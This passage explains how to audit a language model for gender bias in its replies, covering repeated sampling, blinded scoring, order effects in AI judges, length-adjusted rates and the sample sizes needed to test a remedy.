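The solution is to sample each prompt several times and compare the average for the woman's version with the average for the man's. Five replies to each prompt still count as 200 pairs, not 1,000, because replies to the same story are not independent. Bolzoni and Capraro opened a new temporary chat for each of their 50 repetitions so that the model's memory couldn't carry over. When an export restriction interrupted their tests of Claude Fable 5, they compared answers from before and after the break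 in case the model had changed. An audit that runs for weeks should also check for such changes.

Whoever scores the replies shouldn't know the user's sex or identity. This requires hiding the prompts and replacing words such as "boyfriend" and "she" in the replies with neutral ones. For their human check, Si and colleagues also hid the study's hypothesis from the raters and shuffled the order of the replies. An AI judge comparing two replies should see them in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first. GenderBench similarly puts the man's name first in one version of each question and the woman's first in the other.

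Longer replies can inflate counts of words or phrases. A 300-word reply with six comforting phrases and a 150-word reply with three use them at the same rate, but a raw count makes the first look twice as warm. An auditor should report both the count and the rate, because getting half as much help is also a difference in treatment. Telling the model to always write 150 words would make the replies easier to compare but less like the ones people normally get.

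Testing a remedy takes far more pairs than finding a gap. Suppose a remedy cuts the 6-point gap to 3 points. If replies vary as much as in this example, an auditor would need roughly 2,500 pairs before and after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The auditor should also report the rates for men and women separately, since a developer can close the gap by being fairer to men, harsher to women, or both.
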